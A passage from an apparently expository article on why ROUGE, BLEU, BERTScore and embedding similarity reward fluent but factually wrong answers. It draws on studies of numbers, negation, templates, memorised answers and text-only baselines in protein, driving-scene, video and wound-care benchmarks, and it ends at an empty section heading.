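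BERTScore can also detect some changes of meaning that leave the words the same. The PAWS dataset contains pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Zhang and colleagues measured how often each metric scored a true paraphrase above a false one, where guessing gives 0.50. The results were 0.53 for BLEU, 0.54 for ROUGE-L and 0.69 for BERTScore. On ordinary pairs of similar questions, they were 0.71 for BLEU and 0.76 for BERTScore.

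Reimers and Gurevych compared the cosine similarity of sentence embeddings with human similarity ratings on seven datasets. The average rank correlation was 0.75 for their network, 0.55 for averaged vectors from plain BERT, and 0.61 for averages of older fixed word vectors.

These results justify using the metrics to judge whether two texts say roughly the same thing about the same subject. Translations and captions vary a lot in overall quality, so a metric can rank them well while missing many single-word errors. But correct and incorrect answers to a factual question often differ by only one word.

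### Names and dates

Zhang and colleagues acknowledged that BERTScore has trouble with factual errors. They ranked 560 German-to-English translations from most to least similar to their references, once by human score and once by BERTScore. One reference mentions a lack of knowledge of the German language, but the translation says English. That translation ranked 558th by human score and 131st by BERTScore. Another translation, which put an event on Tuesday night instead of Monday night, ranked 413th by human score and 135th by BERTScore.

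BERTScore also made the opposite error, ranking a good translation too low. The translation gave a man's height as 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in, and people ranked it 124th while BERTScore ranked it 551st. The researchers picked these examples because the rankings disagreed, so the examples show that such errors happen but not how often.

*TRUE* (2022) measured how often metrics score a consistent text above an inconsistent one, using 11 datasets in which people had marked whether a text agrees with a source document. Guessing would give 50%. On nine of the datasets, BERTScore's precision variant averaged 71.4%, compared with 63.8% for simple word overlap and 81.5% for an entailment model, which is trained to decide whether one text follows from another. On the other two, which consist of claims to check against Wikipedia, BERTScore got 63.3% and 62.5%. Many false claims in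 one of these two are wrong in a small detail, because annotators wrote claims that were true of one version of a Wikipedia sentence and false of its revision.

### Numbers

In *FinNuE*, Huang, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested BERTScore on more than 9,000 sentences from company filings, financial news and social media, changing only one number at a time. "The company reported a 2% revenue increase" and the same sentence with 20% had a BERTScore of 0.97. BERT splits that sentence into eight tokens, counting the per cent sign, so the formula above gives an s of at least about 0.76 for "2" and "20".

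The score doesn't reliably reflect the size of the error either. "Revenue increased by 4%" scored 0.976 against the same sentence with 40% and 0.964 against the same sentence with 3.56%. Huang and colleagues trace this to tokenisation, which splits "3.56" into the three tokens "3", "." and "56" but keeps "4" and "40" as single tokens that match each other well.

They then ran the comparison in bulk, making several random changes to the same number. BERTScore gave the closest value a higher score than the furthest one 92% of the time, and 83% of the time with trickier edits such as added decimals and shifted dates. So BERTScore does respond to differences between numbers. In a harder test, the researchers changed a number in each of two different sentences and checked whether the smaller change got the higher score. BERTScore was right 67% of the time with random changes and 48% with the trickier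 edits, which is no better than chance. This test is a little unfair because it measures changes in absolute terms, so going from 1,000 to 1,010 counts as ten times the change from 1 to 2. A version of BERT trained further on financial text scored within two percentage points of these results on every test.

For grading answers, the ranking matters less than the 0.97. A reference answer of 2% makes 20% wrong, and 3% is wrong too.

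Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran a similar check on 13 sentence-embedding models in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*. Each of their 1,000 items pairs a question, such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", with two answers that differ only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. A model passes an item if the right answer's vector is closer to the question's. Across 18 ways of writing the numbers, the average pass rate was 54%, compared with 50% for guessing. Embedding models built on large language models did better (56%) than those built on BERT-style networks (51%). The best single result, 74%, came from NV-Embed-v2 on decimals such as 0.8. The average on four-digit numbers was 50%.

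This task is harder than noticing that 20% and 5% differ, because the vectors would have to capture the meaning of "over". Although the task doesn't measure how close a wrong answer is to a reference answer, its results suggest that the exact value of a number has little effect on a sentence's vector.

### Negations, antonyms and swapped roles

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test of whether a wrong near-copy scores higher than a correct paraphrase. For each pair of paraphrases, a program converted one sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, changed one element and turned the graph back into a sentence. The researchers kept only results that an entailment model confidently judged to be contradictions, which left about 13,000 test items. Two annotators agreed that the meaning had changed in at least 98% of a sample of 200.

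Each test item therefore has an original sentence, a paraphrase and an altered near-copy, corresponding to the reference answer, candidate B and candidate A. The table covers 29 embedding models and gives the share of cases in which they scored the altered sentence at least as close to the original as the paraphrase.

| Change | Example | Altered sentence scored as close or closer |
|---|---|---|
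| Antonym | "big" becomes "small" | 31% |
| Negation | "need" becomes "don't need" | 29% |
| Swapped roles | the tiger bites the snake, instead of the reverse | 21% |
| Missing detail | the sentence no longer mentions who was bitten | 10% |
| Broader term | "snake" becomes "animal" | 9% |

Embedding models pass this test more often than they fail it, even for antonyms. They do worse when the paraphrase shares few words with the original. On the roughly one-eighth of items whose paraphrases reused most of the original words, many models scored above 0.90 on a combined accuracy measure. On the rest, the best model, sentence-t5-large, scored 0.80, and the weakest scored 0.34. Candidate B shares only three words with the reference answer, so it belongs with these harder items.

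Cao found a similar failure rate with a different method. He took sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, added a negated copy of the first sentence to each pair, and ran them through ten embedding models. For pairs rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase was closer to the first sentence than the negation was in 77% of cases. For pairs rated as roughly equivalent, the negation was closer slightly more than half the time.

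Length makes this worse, as the dilution argument predicts. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) tests a 44-word sentence about grant funding with the embedding model SONAR. Changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original, while negating the sentence gave 0.98. *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multiple Tasks in Bioinformatics NLP with Prompting* (2025) reports an example from answer grading, in which the researchers used the model GTE-large to compare a reference answer with its negation and other sentences. Only the language model's own answer was closer to the reference than the negated reference was.

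### Scores in a narrow band

The other practical difficulty is that good and bad answers both tend to score high. Human annotators had rated some of Cao's sentence pairs between 0 and 0.2, meaning the sentences shared at most a topic. Most embedding models gave these pairs cosines between 0.2 and 0.8, and the E5 models gave them 0.6 to 1. All the models still gave higher cosines to pairs that people had rated as more similar, so they can rank pairs sensibly. But the same cut-off can't be used for every model, because a cosine of 0.8 can mean "equivalent" in one and "unrelated" in another.

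Some studies label answers as correct using a similarity cut-off of 0.9, which can give the wrong result, as one of Cao's examples shows. The reference sentence is "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity", and people rated the paraphrase "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity" 0.96 for similarity. Across nine models, the paraphrase's cosine similarity to the reference ranged from 0.82 to 0.95, while that of the negated reference ranged from 0.93 to 0.97. A grader with the 0.9 cut-off would reject the paraphrase with six of the models and accept the negation with all nine.

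Scores this close together can hide real differences between systems. *Fusing Knowledge and Language* (Chaudhary, Soni and colleagues, 2025) compared three tools for building knowledge graphs, which are networks of facts extracted from documents. A language model then used each graph to answer 50 questions about ten documents.

| | spaCy | CoreNLP | GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
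| ROUGE-L F1 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.18 |
| METEOR | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.33 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.831 | 0.830 | 0.810 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.852 | 0.850 | 0.872 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.841 | 0.840 | 0.839 |

GraphRAG scored well ahead on the three word-based metrics, but the BERTScore F1 of the three systems differed by only 0.001, partly because GraphRAG's higher recall and lower precision cancelled out. If these scores are on the same scale as those of the German-to-English system above, where unrelated sentences average about 0.83, we could learn very little about any of the answers from a score of 0.84.

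The test had only 50 questions, so it isn't certain that GraphRAG was better. GPT-4, acting as the judge, gave GraphRAG's answers 4.61 out of 5 and the other two systems' answers about 4.2. But it gave the dataset's own reference answers the lowest score, 3.71, which Chaudhary and colleagues attribute to GPT-4 scoring longer, fancier answers above plain ones.

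## Why a text-only model can write answers that resemble the references

A benchmark ranks models by their average score over many questions, not by single answers like candidates A and B. Suppose every question in a test is "On which side is the small pleural effusion?" and every reference answer is "There is a small pleural effusion on the left side", or the same sentence with "right". A text-only model that has learned this sentence only has to guess the side.

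### The expected score

Let the reference answer have n words, of which m are fact-bearing. The model reproduces the other n − m words exactly and gets each fact-bearing word right with probability p. A wrong word takes the place of a right one, so both texts have the same length, and precision, recall and F1 are equal. On average:

Expected ROUGE-1 = ((n − m) + m × p) ÷ n

In the X-ray test, n is 10 and m is 1. A text-only model that picks the side at random has a p of 0.5, so it scores (9 + 0.5) ÷ 10, or 0.95. A vision-language model that reads the side correctly for 90% of patients scores 0.99. The 40-point gap in correctness becomes a 4-point gap in ROUGE-1 because the formula multiplies any difference in p by m ÷ n.

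With BERTScore the gap is smaller still, since a wrong word earns the partial credit s, its similarity to the closest word in the reference:

Expected score = 1 − (m ÷ n) × (1 − p) × (1 − s)

If s is 0.80, as in the earlier illustration, the guessing model scores 0.99 and the vision-language model 0.998, less than one point apart on a 100-point scale. The gap is larger with BLEU-4, which gave candidate A 0.78. Averaged over single answers, the BLEU-4 scores are 0.89 for the guessing model and 0.98 for the vision-language model.

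We can add two models to the comparison. One names the correct side for every patient but writes like candidate B, and the other uses the standard sentence but always names the wrong side. The 0.77 in the table depends on the similarities invented for candidate B.

| Model | ROUGE-1 | With partial credit (s = 0.80) | Fact-bearing word only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard sentence, right for 90% of patients | 0.99 | 0.998 | 0.90 |
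| Standard sentence, random guess | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Standard sentence, always wrong | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Own wording, always right | 0.32 | 0.77 | 1.00 |

The model that is right about every patient has the lowest ROUGE-1 score but the highest accuracy on the word that carries the fact. Even if it used the standard sentence and replaced just two ordinary words in each answer, it would score 0.80, still below the model that is always wrong.

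### When the formula fails

The formula assumes that the model can predict every ordinary word of the reference answer. If it matches only a share w of them, the expected score becomes:

Expected ROUGE-1 = ((n − m) × w + m × p) ÷ n

In the X-ray test, w (matching ordinary words) counts nine times as much as p (correctness). If several radiologists wrote the references in their own styles, a text-only model might match only half the ordinary words, and random guessing would then score 0.50 instead of 0.95. The metric still wouldn't be a better test of facts, because a model that matches five percentage points more of the ordinary words gains 0.045, enough to outweigh a 40-point gap in correctness.

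Open questions are harder for a text-only model. When the question is "What does this chest X-ray show?", the words "small", "pleural", "effusion" and "left" are all fact-bearing, so m is 4 and a 40-point gap in p becomes 16 points. The model also has to guess the finding, which is much harder than guessing a side. The reference for a patient with clear lungs would be a different sentence.

A long answer with many facts can also score well despite errors. Suppose a 30-word answer has three words that state facts, each with an 80% chance of being right, and the other 27 words match the reference. Its expected ROUGE-1 is 0.98, but if the errors are independent, all three words are right only about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51). For a one-word answer, expected ROUGE-1 equals the probability that the word is right.

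According to the formula, similarity metrics work when two models have learned the same wording equally well, because the one that gets more facts right then scores higher, as in the table's first two rows. The ranking goes wrong when models differ in how well they have learned the wording.

### Words from the question

A text-only model can take some of the reference answer's wording from the question. "On which side is the small pleural effusion?" has eight words, and seven of them are in the 10-word reference answer. A model that repeats the question as its answer gets a ROUGE-1 F1 of 2 × 7 ÷ (8 + 10), or 0.78, which is more than double candidate B's score, even though it doesn't name a side.

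*Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (Krishna, Roy and Iyyer, 2021) tested how well a copied question scores as an answer on ELI5, a collection of questions and paragraph-length answers from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". Each answer was the question repeated five times, since longer texts tend to get a higher ROUGE-L. These answers scored 20.0 out of 100 on the validation questions. RAG and BART + DPR, two published systems that retrieve Wikipedia passages and write an answer from them, scored 16.1 and 18.5. On the test questions, the repeated question scored 16.9, above RAG (14.1) but below BART + DPR (17.4).

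### Templates and fine-tuning

Benchmark builders often produce thousands of reference answers by inserting facts into a few stock sentences. *Mol-Instructions* (2023), a large set of questions and answers about molecules and proteins, includes tasks such as describing a protein's function and scores them with ROUGE. The evidence for these descriptions is the protein's sequence, a string of letters that stand for its amino acids. Models receive this string, so they are not strictly text-only, but most language models get little information from it.

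*Rethinking Text-based Protein Understanding* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real counterpart to candidates A and B. The reference answer begins "Upon evaluating your submitted sequence, our predictive algorithms suggest the presence of" and ends with "ABC transporter domains". One answer has the same opening but wrongly names three other domains (a domain is a distinct working part of a protein), and it gets a ROUGE-L of 0.83 and a BLEU of 0.73. The other names the ABC transporter domains after a different opening, and gets 0.27 and 0.04. The wrong answer contains 13 of the reference's 15 words in the same order. With n at 15, m at 2 and p at 0, the formula gives 0.87, slightly above the actual ROUGE-L because the wrong answer is one word longer than the reference. *QLoRA Fine-Tuning of Ministral LLM for Sequence-to-Function Protein Annotation* (2026) points out the same problem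 in enzyme descriptions, where a text can follow the reference closely and still name the wrong substrate, the molecule that the enzyme acts on.

A model learns a template through fine-tuning, which is further training on a benchmark's own examples. During fine-tuning, the model usually learns to predict each next word of the reference answers. Template words make up most of those answers and are the easiest to predict, so a model can get much better at this task without learning anything about proteins.

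Example answers in the prompt have a similar effect. Wu and colleagues built a system that gives GPT-4.1 example answers along with notes on similar proteins from a database. On 256 questions, removing the example answers lowered ROUGE-L from 34.7 to 26.4, while removing one of the two search indexes that supplied the notes lowered it only to 32.3. The researchers also used their own metric, Entity-BLEU, which applies BLEU to just the biological names in the generated and reference answers. Removing the examples lowered Entity-BLEU from 56.2 to 46.7, and removing the index lowered it to 44.8. So the two changes reduced factual accuracy by similar amounts, as measured by Entity-BLEU, but removing the examples lowered ROUGE-L over three times as much.

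In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, Alshamlan (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on 487 cases to turn a list of findings, such as tumour type, location and side, into a short radiology impression. The model never saw the scan. Its BERTScore on 141 test cases was 0.951, compared with the 0.805 another group reported for a larger model fine-tuned on 21,152 real hospital reports. Alshamlan withdrew a claim about the high score because of template overlap.

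An earlier version of the paper concluded that the model wrote clinically coherent impressions. Alshamlan retracted that conclusion because she had run no baseline and because the findings and the reference impressions came from the same annotations, which makes the task close to filling in a template. She thinks template overlap is the most likely explanation but did not test it. The model's ROUGE-1 was only 0.686, which suggests that words without an exact match still earned partial credit of roughly 0.84 or more.

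The model also invented facts despite its high score. It sometimes gave tumour sizes in millimetres or centimetres, although the image analysis that supplied its findings at that stage measured only in pixels. Alshamlan did not count how often this happened.

### Reused training answers

A model can also reuse whole answers from its training data if the test questions are close enough to the training questions. Wu and colleagues measured this for protein benchmarks by finding the most similar training protein for each test protein and checking whether the two had the same answer. The answers matched for more than half of the test items in most tasks, and for over 95% in some. In *Unlocking Biological Workflows for Robust Protein-Text Question Answering*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported matches for over 90% of *Mol-Instructions*.

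Copying the answer of the nearest training protein scored an average ROUGE-L of 66.7 across four *Mol-Instructions* tasks, while the best of eight fine-tuned models scored 63.4. This method does use the evidence, because it compares sequences, and biologists routinely infer a protein's function from its relatives. But a test on which copying scores so well reveals little about how a model would handle an unfamiliar protein.

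Wu and colleagues built Prot-Inst-OOD, a new version of the *Mol-Instructions* test, by moving proteins into the training set if their answers could be copied from training examples. Ding and colleagues ran a fine-tuned version of the language model Llama-3.1-8B on both tests. On questions about which reaction an enzyme speeds up, its Entity-BLEU fell from 60.8 on *Mol-Instructions* to 0.5 on Prot-Inst-OOD, so it named almost nothing correctly. Its ROUGE-L fell only from 64.8 to 43.0. Keeping about two-thirds of that score with almost none of the facts right is roughly what we'd expect from a model that had learned the template and memorised the answers.

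ELI5 has the same kind of overlap. Annotators checked 300 of its validation questions for Krishna and colleagues and found that 81% had a paraphrase in the training set. For each validation question, the researchers also took the answers to the seven most similar training questions and picked the one with the highest ROUGE-L against the reference. These copied answers scored 28.5, higher than any system, but a real system couldn't choose answers this way because it wouldn't have the reference.

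However, the overlap doesn't explain the score of the researchers' own system. Its ROUGE-L was 24.3 on the questions with a paraphrase in the training set and 24.8 on the others. Both figures come from small samples, but they suggest that the system was mostly reusing a general style rather than particular answers.

### Answers written from unrelated evidence

Krishna and colleagues' system led the public ELI5 leaderboard. It was designed to write answers from Wikipedia passages it retrieved about the question, but the answers seemed to depend little on those passages. When the researchers replaced them with random ones, the system's ROUGE-L fell only from 24.42 to 24.20. Human volunteers also saw little difference. They preferred the answers written from relevant passages 40% of the time and those written from random passages 33% of the time, and called the rest ties.

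So the answers were largely ungrounded in the passages, although the model may have known some of the facts from training. RAG and BART + DPR, which also retrieve passages, are built partly on BART but scored lower than BART did without retrieval.

The simple formula doesn't apply to ELI5 answers, which are long and varied. Scores are all low and fall in a narrow range. A random training-set answer on an unrelated topic had a ROUGE-L of 16.2, and the system had 24.4. The longest human answer to each question, scored against the other human answers, had 21.2. The system scored higher than people did, but the volunteers preferred the human answers by 68% to 14%.

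Length explains part of the system's advantage. Cutting its answers to a tenth of their length lowered ROUGE-L from 24.4 to 17.4. Repeating the shortened text until it was as long as the original raised the score only to 18.2, so a long answer also needs varied, plausible words to score well.

Roy, Balapanuru and colleagues (2022, *Investigating the Generative Approach for Question Answering in E-Commerce*) found the same insensitivity in two systems that answer shoppers' questions from product reviews. When they replaced the relevant reviews with random reviews of other products, ROUGE-1 fell by only 0.4 to 1.2 points. The scores were the best reported for this task at the time, but they were low, between 14 and 19 out of 100.

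Even the best-scoring answers were often wrong. Roy and colleagues read 100 answers with a ROUGE-1 above 20 from each system, and found 54% of one system's and 56% of the other's to be incorrect. One customer asked how wide a product was at the base. The reference answer was about 3 inches, but the systems answered 9 and 12 inches, with ROUGE-1 scores of 25 and 26. The researchers also checked answers to questions involving numbers, and found that one system got 2 of 400 right and the other got none of 100.

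The systems also overused stock phrases from the training answers. About 3% of the training answers for sports products contained "I don't know" or something similar, compared with 6.9% of the generated answers. For home products, the shares were 3.6% and 16.3%. These phrases match the style of the references and make no claim about the product. They show that the models had learned common wordings, but they did not raise ROUGE. After the researchers removed such answers from the training data, one system's ROUGE-1 on home products rose from 14.4 to 16.2, and both systems' scores on sports products barely changed.

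### Scoring only the names

The reversal in the X-ray table also occurs in practice. The results below are all from Prot-Inst-OOD. The first four rows are for questions about which domains a protein contains, and the last two are averages over four tasks. In each pair, the second system can look up information about similar proteins and the first cannot.

| System | ROUGE-L | Entity-BLEU |
|---|---|---|
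| GPT-4.1 with example answers (Wu and colleagues) | 38.7 | 0.1 |
| GPT-4.1 with examples and retrieved notes (Wu and colleagues) | 22.5 | 32.0 |
| Fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B (Ding and colleagues) | 42.8 | 2.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B with a database search (Ding and colleagues) | 12.3 | 28.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro alone | 26.0 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with ProtQueSt, a retrieval system | 21.2 | 35.4 |

The DeepSeek results come from *QProtFuse* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which also used an LLM judge. The judge agreed with Entity-BLEU and gave the model 5.05 out of 10 alone and 6.51 with ProtQueSt. In all three pairs, ROUGE-L is higher for the system that gets almost none of the names right.

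Looking up information doesn't always lower ROUGE-L. Pan and colleagues' retrieval system raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's ROUGE-L from 26.0 to 31.0, its Entity-BLEU from 0.8 to 28.7 and its judge score from 5.05 to 6.68. Prot2Text-V2, a protein model fine-tuned on the benchmark's training set, learned both the usual wording and a fair number of the facts, with a ROUGE-L of 48.2, an Entity-BLEU of 28.1 and a judge score of 6.61. On the domain questions, the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B had a ROUGE-L almost as high as Prot2Text-V2's but got hardly any of the facts right.

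## Text-only models on benchmarks that use similarity metrics

The protein models that scored well on ROUGE-L were given each protein's sequence but extracted little information from it. A more direct test is to compare, on the same questions, the scores of a text-only model and a model that has the image or video. By the expected-score formula, the gap between their scores should be small when the reference answers are sentences in a predictable style, and large when the answers are little more than the fact itself.

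### Outdoor videos

*WildQA* (Castro, Deng and colleagues, 2022) compared models with and without video input, using 369 outdoor videos about farming, geography, survival, natural disasters and the military. People who knew these subjects wrote 916 questions, and the reference answers averaged nine words. The researchers fine-tuned the language model T5 on the questions for 30% of the videos and tested it on the remaining 652 questions. One version of T5 received only the question, and another also received numerical features that a separate network extracted from each second of video. The best-scoring version also learned to mark the part of the video that supports the answer.

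| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common training answer | 10.6 | 0.0 | 10.6 |
| Answer to the most similar training question | 19.5 | 6.2 | 18.7 |
| T5, question only | 33.8 | 17.7 | 32.4 |
| T5, question and video | 33.1 | 17.3 | 31.9 |
| T5, question and video, also trained to find the evidence | 34.0 | 18.8 | 32.8 |
| People | 40.8 | 18.1 | 36.3 |

The text-only model essentially tied with the versions that had the video. ROUGE-1 varied by 0.2 to 0.5 points between training runs of the same model, so the best version's 0.2-point lead could easily be noise.

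Castro and colleagues suggest that T5 had trouble attending to the right moments of the video, and that learning to find the evidence helped. Their other results make the second claim doubtful. The version with the best ROUGE scores got 1.4 out of 100 on a measure of how well a system located the evidence, compared with 2.5 for picking a part of the video at random and 18.4 for people.

The study did not separately measure whether the answers were right, so its scores can't show whether the video features were of little use to T5 or helped it get a few more facts right with little effect on ROUGE.

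Castro and colleagues scored each person's answers against those of the other annotators, and people reached only 40.8 on ROUGE-1. Always giving the most common answer scores 10.6. That leaves a usable range of about 30 points, and T5 scored three-quarters of the way up that range without seeing a video.

On *WildQA*, the best model scored 18.8 on ROUGE-2 and people scored 18.1. *WildQA* attributes this to annotators tending to use the same word for an object but phrasing their answers very differently. When asked where a road is, annotators answered that it was in a tundra environment, that it was in an elevated area, that "the road zig-zags across the landscape" and that "the road winds through a mountainous landscape". All four answers could be true, but the last two share only one word pair, "the road", which gives them a ROUGE-2 F1 of 0.18. A fine-tuned model can score higher than people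 by learning the most typical phrasing, so a human-level ROUGE-2 on *WildQA* is not evidence of human-level understanding.

People score higher on these metrics when the answers are short and the benchmark accepts more of them. For *FIBER*, Castro, Wang and colleagues (2021) blanked out noun phrases in video captions and collected about 13 acceptable answers for each blank. People scored 82.5 on word-overlap F1, and the best model, which had both the caption and the video, scored 71.4.

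### Driving scenes with black images

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) used a factual measure alongside the similarity metrics. Their benchmark, DriveBench, has 1,261 questions about 200 driving scenes from a car's cameras. They tested 12 vision-language models with the real images and then with black ones, which left only the text.

The open-ended questions include 600 on planning, such as which actions are safe in the scene, and 61 on prediction, such as which objects the driver should notice first and what to do about them. Xie and colleagues scored the answers with BLEU, ROUGE-L and an LLM judge, GPT-3.5, which followed a detailed 100-point marking scheme. They also scored the multiple-choice questions by accuracy.

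The table gives the planning results for 11 of the 12 models. It omits Oryx because the paper prints identical ROUGE-L figures for that model on planning and prediction.

| Model | ROUGE-L, real images | ROUGE-L, black images | Judge, real images | Judge, black images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 6.5 | 6.4 | 75.8 | 73.2 |
| DriveLM | 53.1 | 46.8 | 68.7 | 65.2 |
| Qwen2-VL 72B | 12.3 | 13.2 | 61.3 | 53.4 |
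| Phi-3 | 9.4 | 10.1 | 60.0 | 46.9 |
| Qwen2-VL 7B | 9.6 | 8.3 | 57.0 | 41.7 |
| InternVL2 | 4.1 | 9.5 | 53.3 | 34.6 |
| Dolphins | 12.9 | 14.8 | 52.9 | 61.0 |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 5.7 | 7.8 | 45.3 | 27.6 |
| LLaVA-1.5 13B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 34.3 | 38.9 |
| Phi-3.5 | 6.2 | 8.3 | 31.9 | 46.3 |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 8.8 | 10.0 | 29.2 | 32.5 |

Without the images, eight of the 11 models scored higher on ROUGE-L, usually by a point or two, but only four got higher judge scores. Qwen2-VL 72B, Phi-3, InternVL2 and LLaVA-NeXT improved on ROUGE-L while their judge scores fell by 8 to 19 points. No model's judge score rose while its ROUGE-L score fell.

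LLaVA-NeXT is the clearest of these cases. Xie and colleagues also tested the models on 15 kinds of damaged images, such as foggy or blurred ones. LLaVA-NeXT's ROUGE-L stayed between 5.4 and 5.9 on all of them, and its judge score stayed above 41. With black images, it had its highest ROUGE-L and its lowest judge score of any setting. InternVL2's rise in ROUGE-L from 4.1 to 9.5 is weaker evidence, because its ROUGE-L also varied between 4 and 12 on the damaged images. A change in the length or format of its answers is a more likely cause than the missing images.

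### Why DriveLM scored so high

With black images, DriveLM had a ROUGE-L of 46.8, seven times GPT-4o's score with real images. The judge scored GPT-4o higher, at 75.8 to DriveLM's 65.2.

DriveLM is a 7-billion-parameter model that Xie and colleagues fine-tuned on the dataset from which they took the questions. Many of the planning reference answers follow a formula. For two different scenes in the paper, the 24-word reference answer is that the car should keep going at the same speed, because there is no safety issue, and that the probability is high. A 20-word answer that keeps the formula but has the car turning left matches 18 words in order, so its ROUGE-L is 2 × 18 ÷ (24 + 20), or 0.82.

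For one of these scenes, GPT-4o also recommended keeping the current speed, but it wrote about 165 words, covering three possible actions and the likelihood of each. Even if that answer contained all 24 words of the reference in order, its ROUGE-L would be only about 0.25.

Xie and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on this small dataset mainly taught DriveLM the answer template. They drew the test scenes from the dataset's training portion, so DriveLM may also have seen some of the actual answers.

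BLEU gave similar results. On the prediction questions with real images, models with a high BLEU-4 also had a high ROUGE-L. DriveLM had by far the highest ROUGE-L, but the judge ranked it below GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL 72B. That BLEU and ROUGE agree is only weak support for either, because both count the same shared phrases. Among answers with a ROUGE-L of about 0.2, the judge's scores varied widely.

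### Questions that a template could not answer

Without images, most models did much worse on the prediction questions. GPT-4o's judge score fell only from 51.30 to 49.05, and three other models tied or improved. The remaining eight lost between 7 and 44 points. DriveLM fell from 44.33 to 4.70, Qwen2-VL 72B from 49.35 to 5.57 and Phi-3.5 from 45.13 to 4.92.

One likely reason is that a stock answer is less useful here, because a prediction question can ask for the first, second and third object to notice, the state of each and the right response to each. But with only 61 questions, the exact figures are less certain than those for planning.

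ROUGE-L showed only part of this drop. Qwen2-VL 72B's ROUGE-L fell by about a third, from 23.4 to 16.1, while its judge score fell by nearly nine-tenths. Phi-3.5's ROUGE-L fell only from 19.4 to 18.8. Xie and colleagues' ROUGE-L figures for DriveLM on these questions can't be used because they repeat its multiple-choice accuracies.

Judge scores near 5 probably mean the models refused to answer or wrote something unusable. The paper's example marking scheme for prediction gives 30 of the 100 points for logical flow, clarity and grammar, and a fluent wrong answer should earn many of those. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation. On perception questions with three options, such as whether a vehicle is turning or going ahead, Qwen2-VL 72B's accuracy fell from 60% to 23.5% and DriveLM's from 40% to 23%. Both final scores are below the 33% expected from random guessing.

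Other models did no worse on those questions without the images. GPT-4o got 59.0% with the images and 59.5% without. LLaVA-1.5 got 50% in both cases because it always chose "Going ahead", which was the right answer half the time. The questions also include the camera's name and the object's position in the picture, which helps a model guess.

### How far to trust the judge

The judge made factual errors of its own. One planning question gives the position of an object, which is a motorcycle, and the reference answer is to keep going at the same speed. With the image, Qwen2-VL 72B mistook the motorcycle for a stop sign and advised stopping, and the judge gave this answer 43. Without the image, the model guessed that the object was a pedestrian or something stationary and advised slowing down or stopping. The judge gave this answer 77, although it was also wrong according to the reference.

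The score also depends on how much information the judge receives. In another scene, a model advised slowing or stopping for a truck, while the reference answer was again to keep going. The judge gave the model's answer 86 when it had only the marking scheme and the reference answer. Adding the question lowered the score to 65, and adding a description of the objects lowered it to 60.

GPT-4o's steady scores may therefore be partly due to a lenient judge. On planning, GPT-4o scored higher with black images than any other model did with real ones, which makes sense if the judge gives high marks for sensible general driving advice. But LLaVA-NeXT's and Qwen2-VL 72B's scores fell, which shows that the judge's scores can reflect missing evidence when ROUGE-L doesn't.

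All 12 models date from 2023 and 2024, and GPT-3.5 is older, so these scores are a poor guide to how well current models understand driving scenes. The problem with ROUGE-L comes from comparing a short template with long explanations, so it doesn't depend on the age of the models.

### Examples from similar patients

Wu and colleagues' protein system scored higher on ROUGE-L with example answers in its prompt. Karim and Uzuner (2025), in *MasonNLP at MEDIQA-WV 2025*, tested the same effect in a competition where models answer patients' questions about photographs of wounds. They used Llama 4 Scout, a general vision-language model, on 93 cases, each with three reference answers written by medical professionals.

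All four prompts included the patient's photographs, so none of them tested a text-only model. The first had no examples, and the second had two fixed examples. The other two included the two most similar cases from the training data, which the system found by text alone for one prompt and by text and images together for the other. In the table, DeltaBLEU is a variant of BLEU for tasks with several reference answers, and the last three columns are scores from LLM judges.

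| Examples in the prompt | DeltaBLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | DeepSeek-V3 | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 | 14.0 | 29.0 | 20.0 | 21.6 | 21.6 |
| Two fixed | 4.7 | 23.5 | 41.6 | 35.0 | 33.9 | 33.9 |
| Two similar, found by text | 7.3 | 43.3 | 60.4 | 58.9 | 56.5 | 53.2 |
| Two similar, found by text and images | 8.9 | 42.2 | 59.0 | 53.6 | 55.4 | 55.4 |

Replacing the fixed examples with similar cases found by text raised ROUGE-L from 23.5 to 43.3. The judges' scores rose by 19 to 24 points, so here the similarity metrics and the judges' scores improved together. Using images to find the examples scored higher than text search on deltaBLEU and with the GPT-4o judge, but slightly lower on ROUGE-L and BERTScore and with the other two judges. Karim and Uzuner suggest that images helped with details such as the site of the wound, but that some of the cases found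 with them were not very relevant.

The rise in ROUGE-L overstates the improvement in content. Without examples, the model often failed to produce the required output format, which accounts for much of its low score. With examples found by text and images, its answers also grew from an average of 18 words to 28, closer to the 47 words of the reference answers.

Karim and Uzuner did not have the reference answers for the test cases, so they checked the content in other ways. With no examples, 31 of the 93 answers said that a wound was infected although nothing in the patient's message suggested it. With examples found by text and images, only six did. This check ignores the photograph, so it would count an infection that the model correctly saw there as an error. Other checks showed no improvement. The model covered stitches in 4 of the 13 cases where patients asked about them, and tetanus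 in 4 of 7, with or without the examples, although ROUGE-L tripled from 14.0 to 42.2 when the examples were added.

The two kinds of score differ more sharply on the competition's leaderboard. The winning entry and one from a team called DermaVQA had nearly equal ROUGE-L scores, 45.6 and 45.5. But when three judges rated the answers for usefulness and clinical appropriateness, they gave the winner between 65 and 72 points and DermaVQA between 37 and 46.

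### Slides as text or as images

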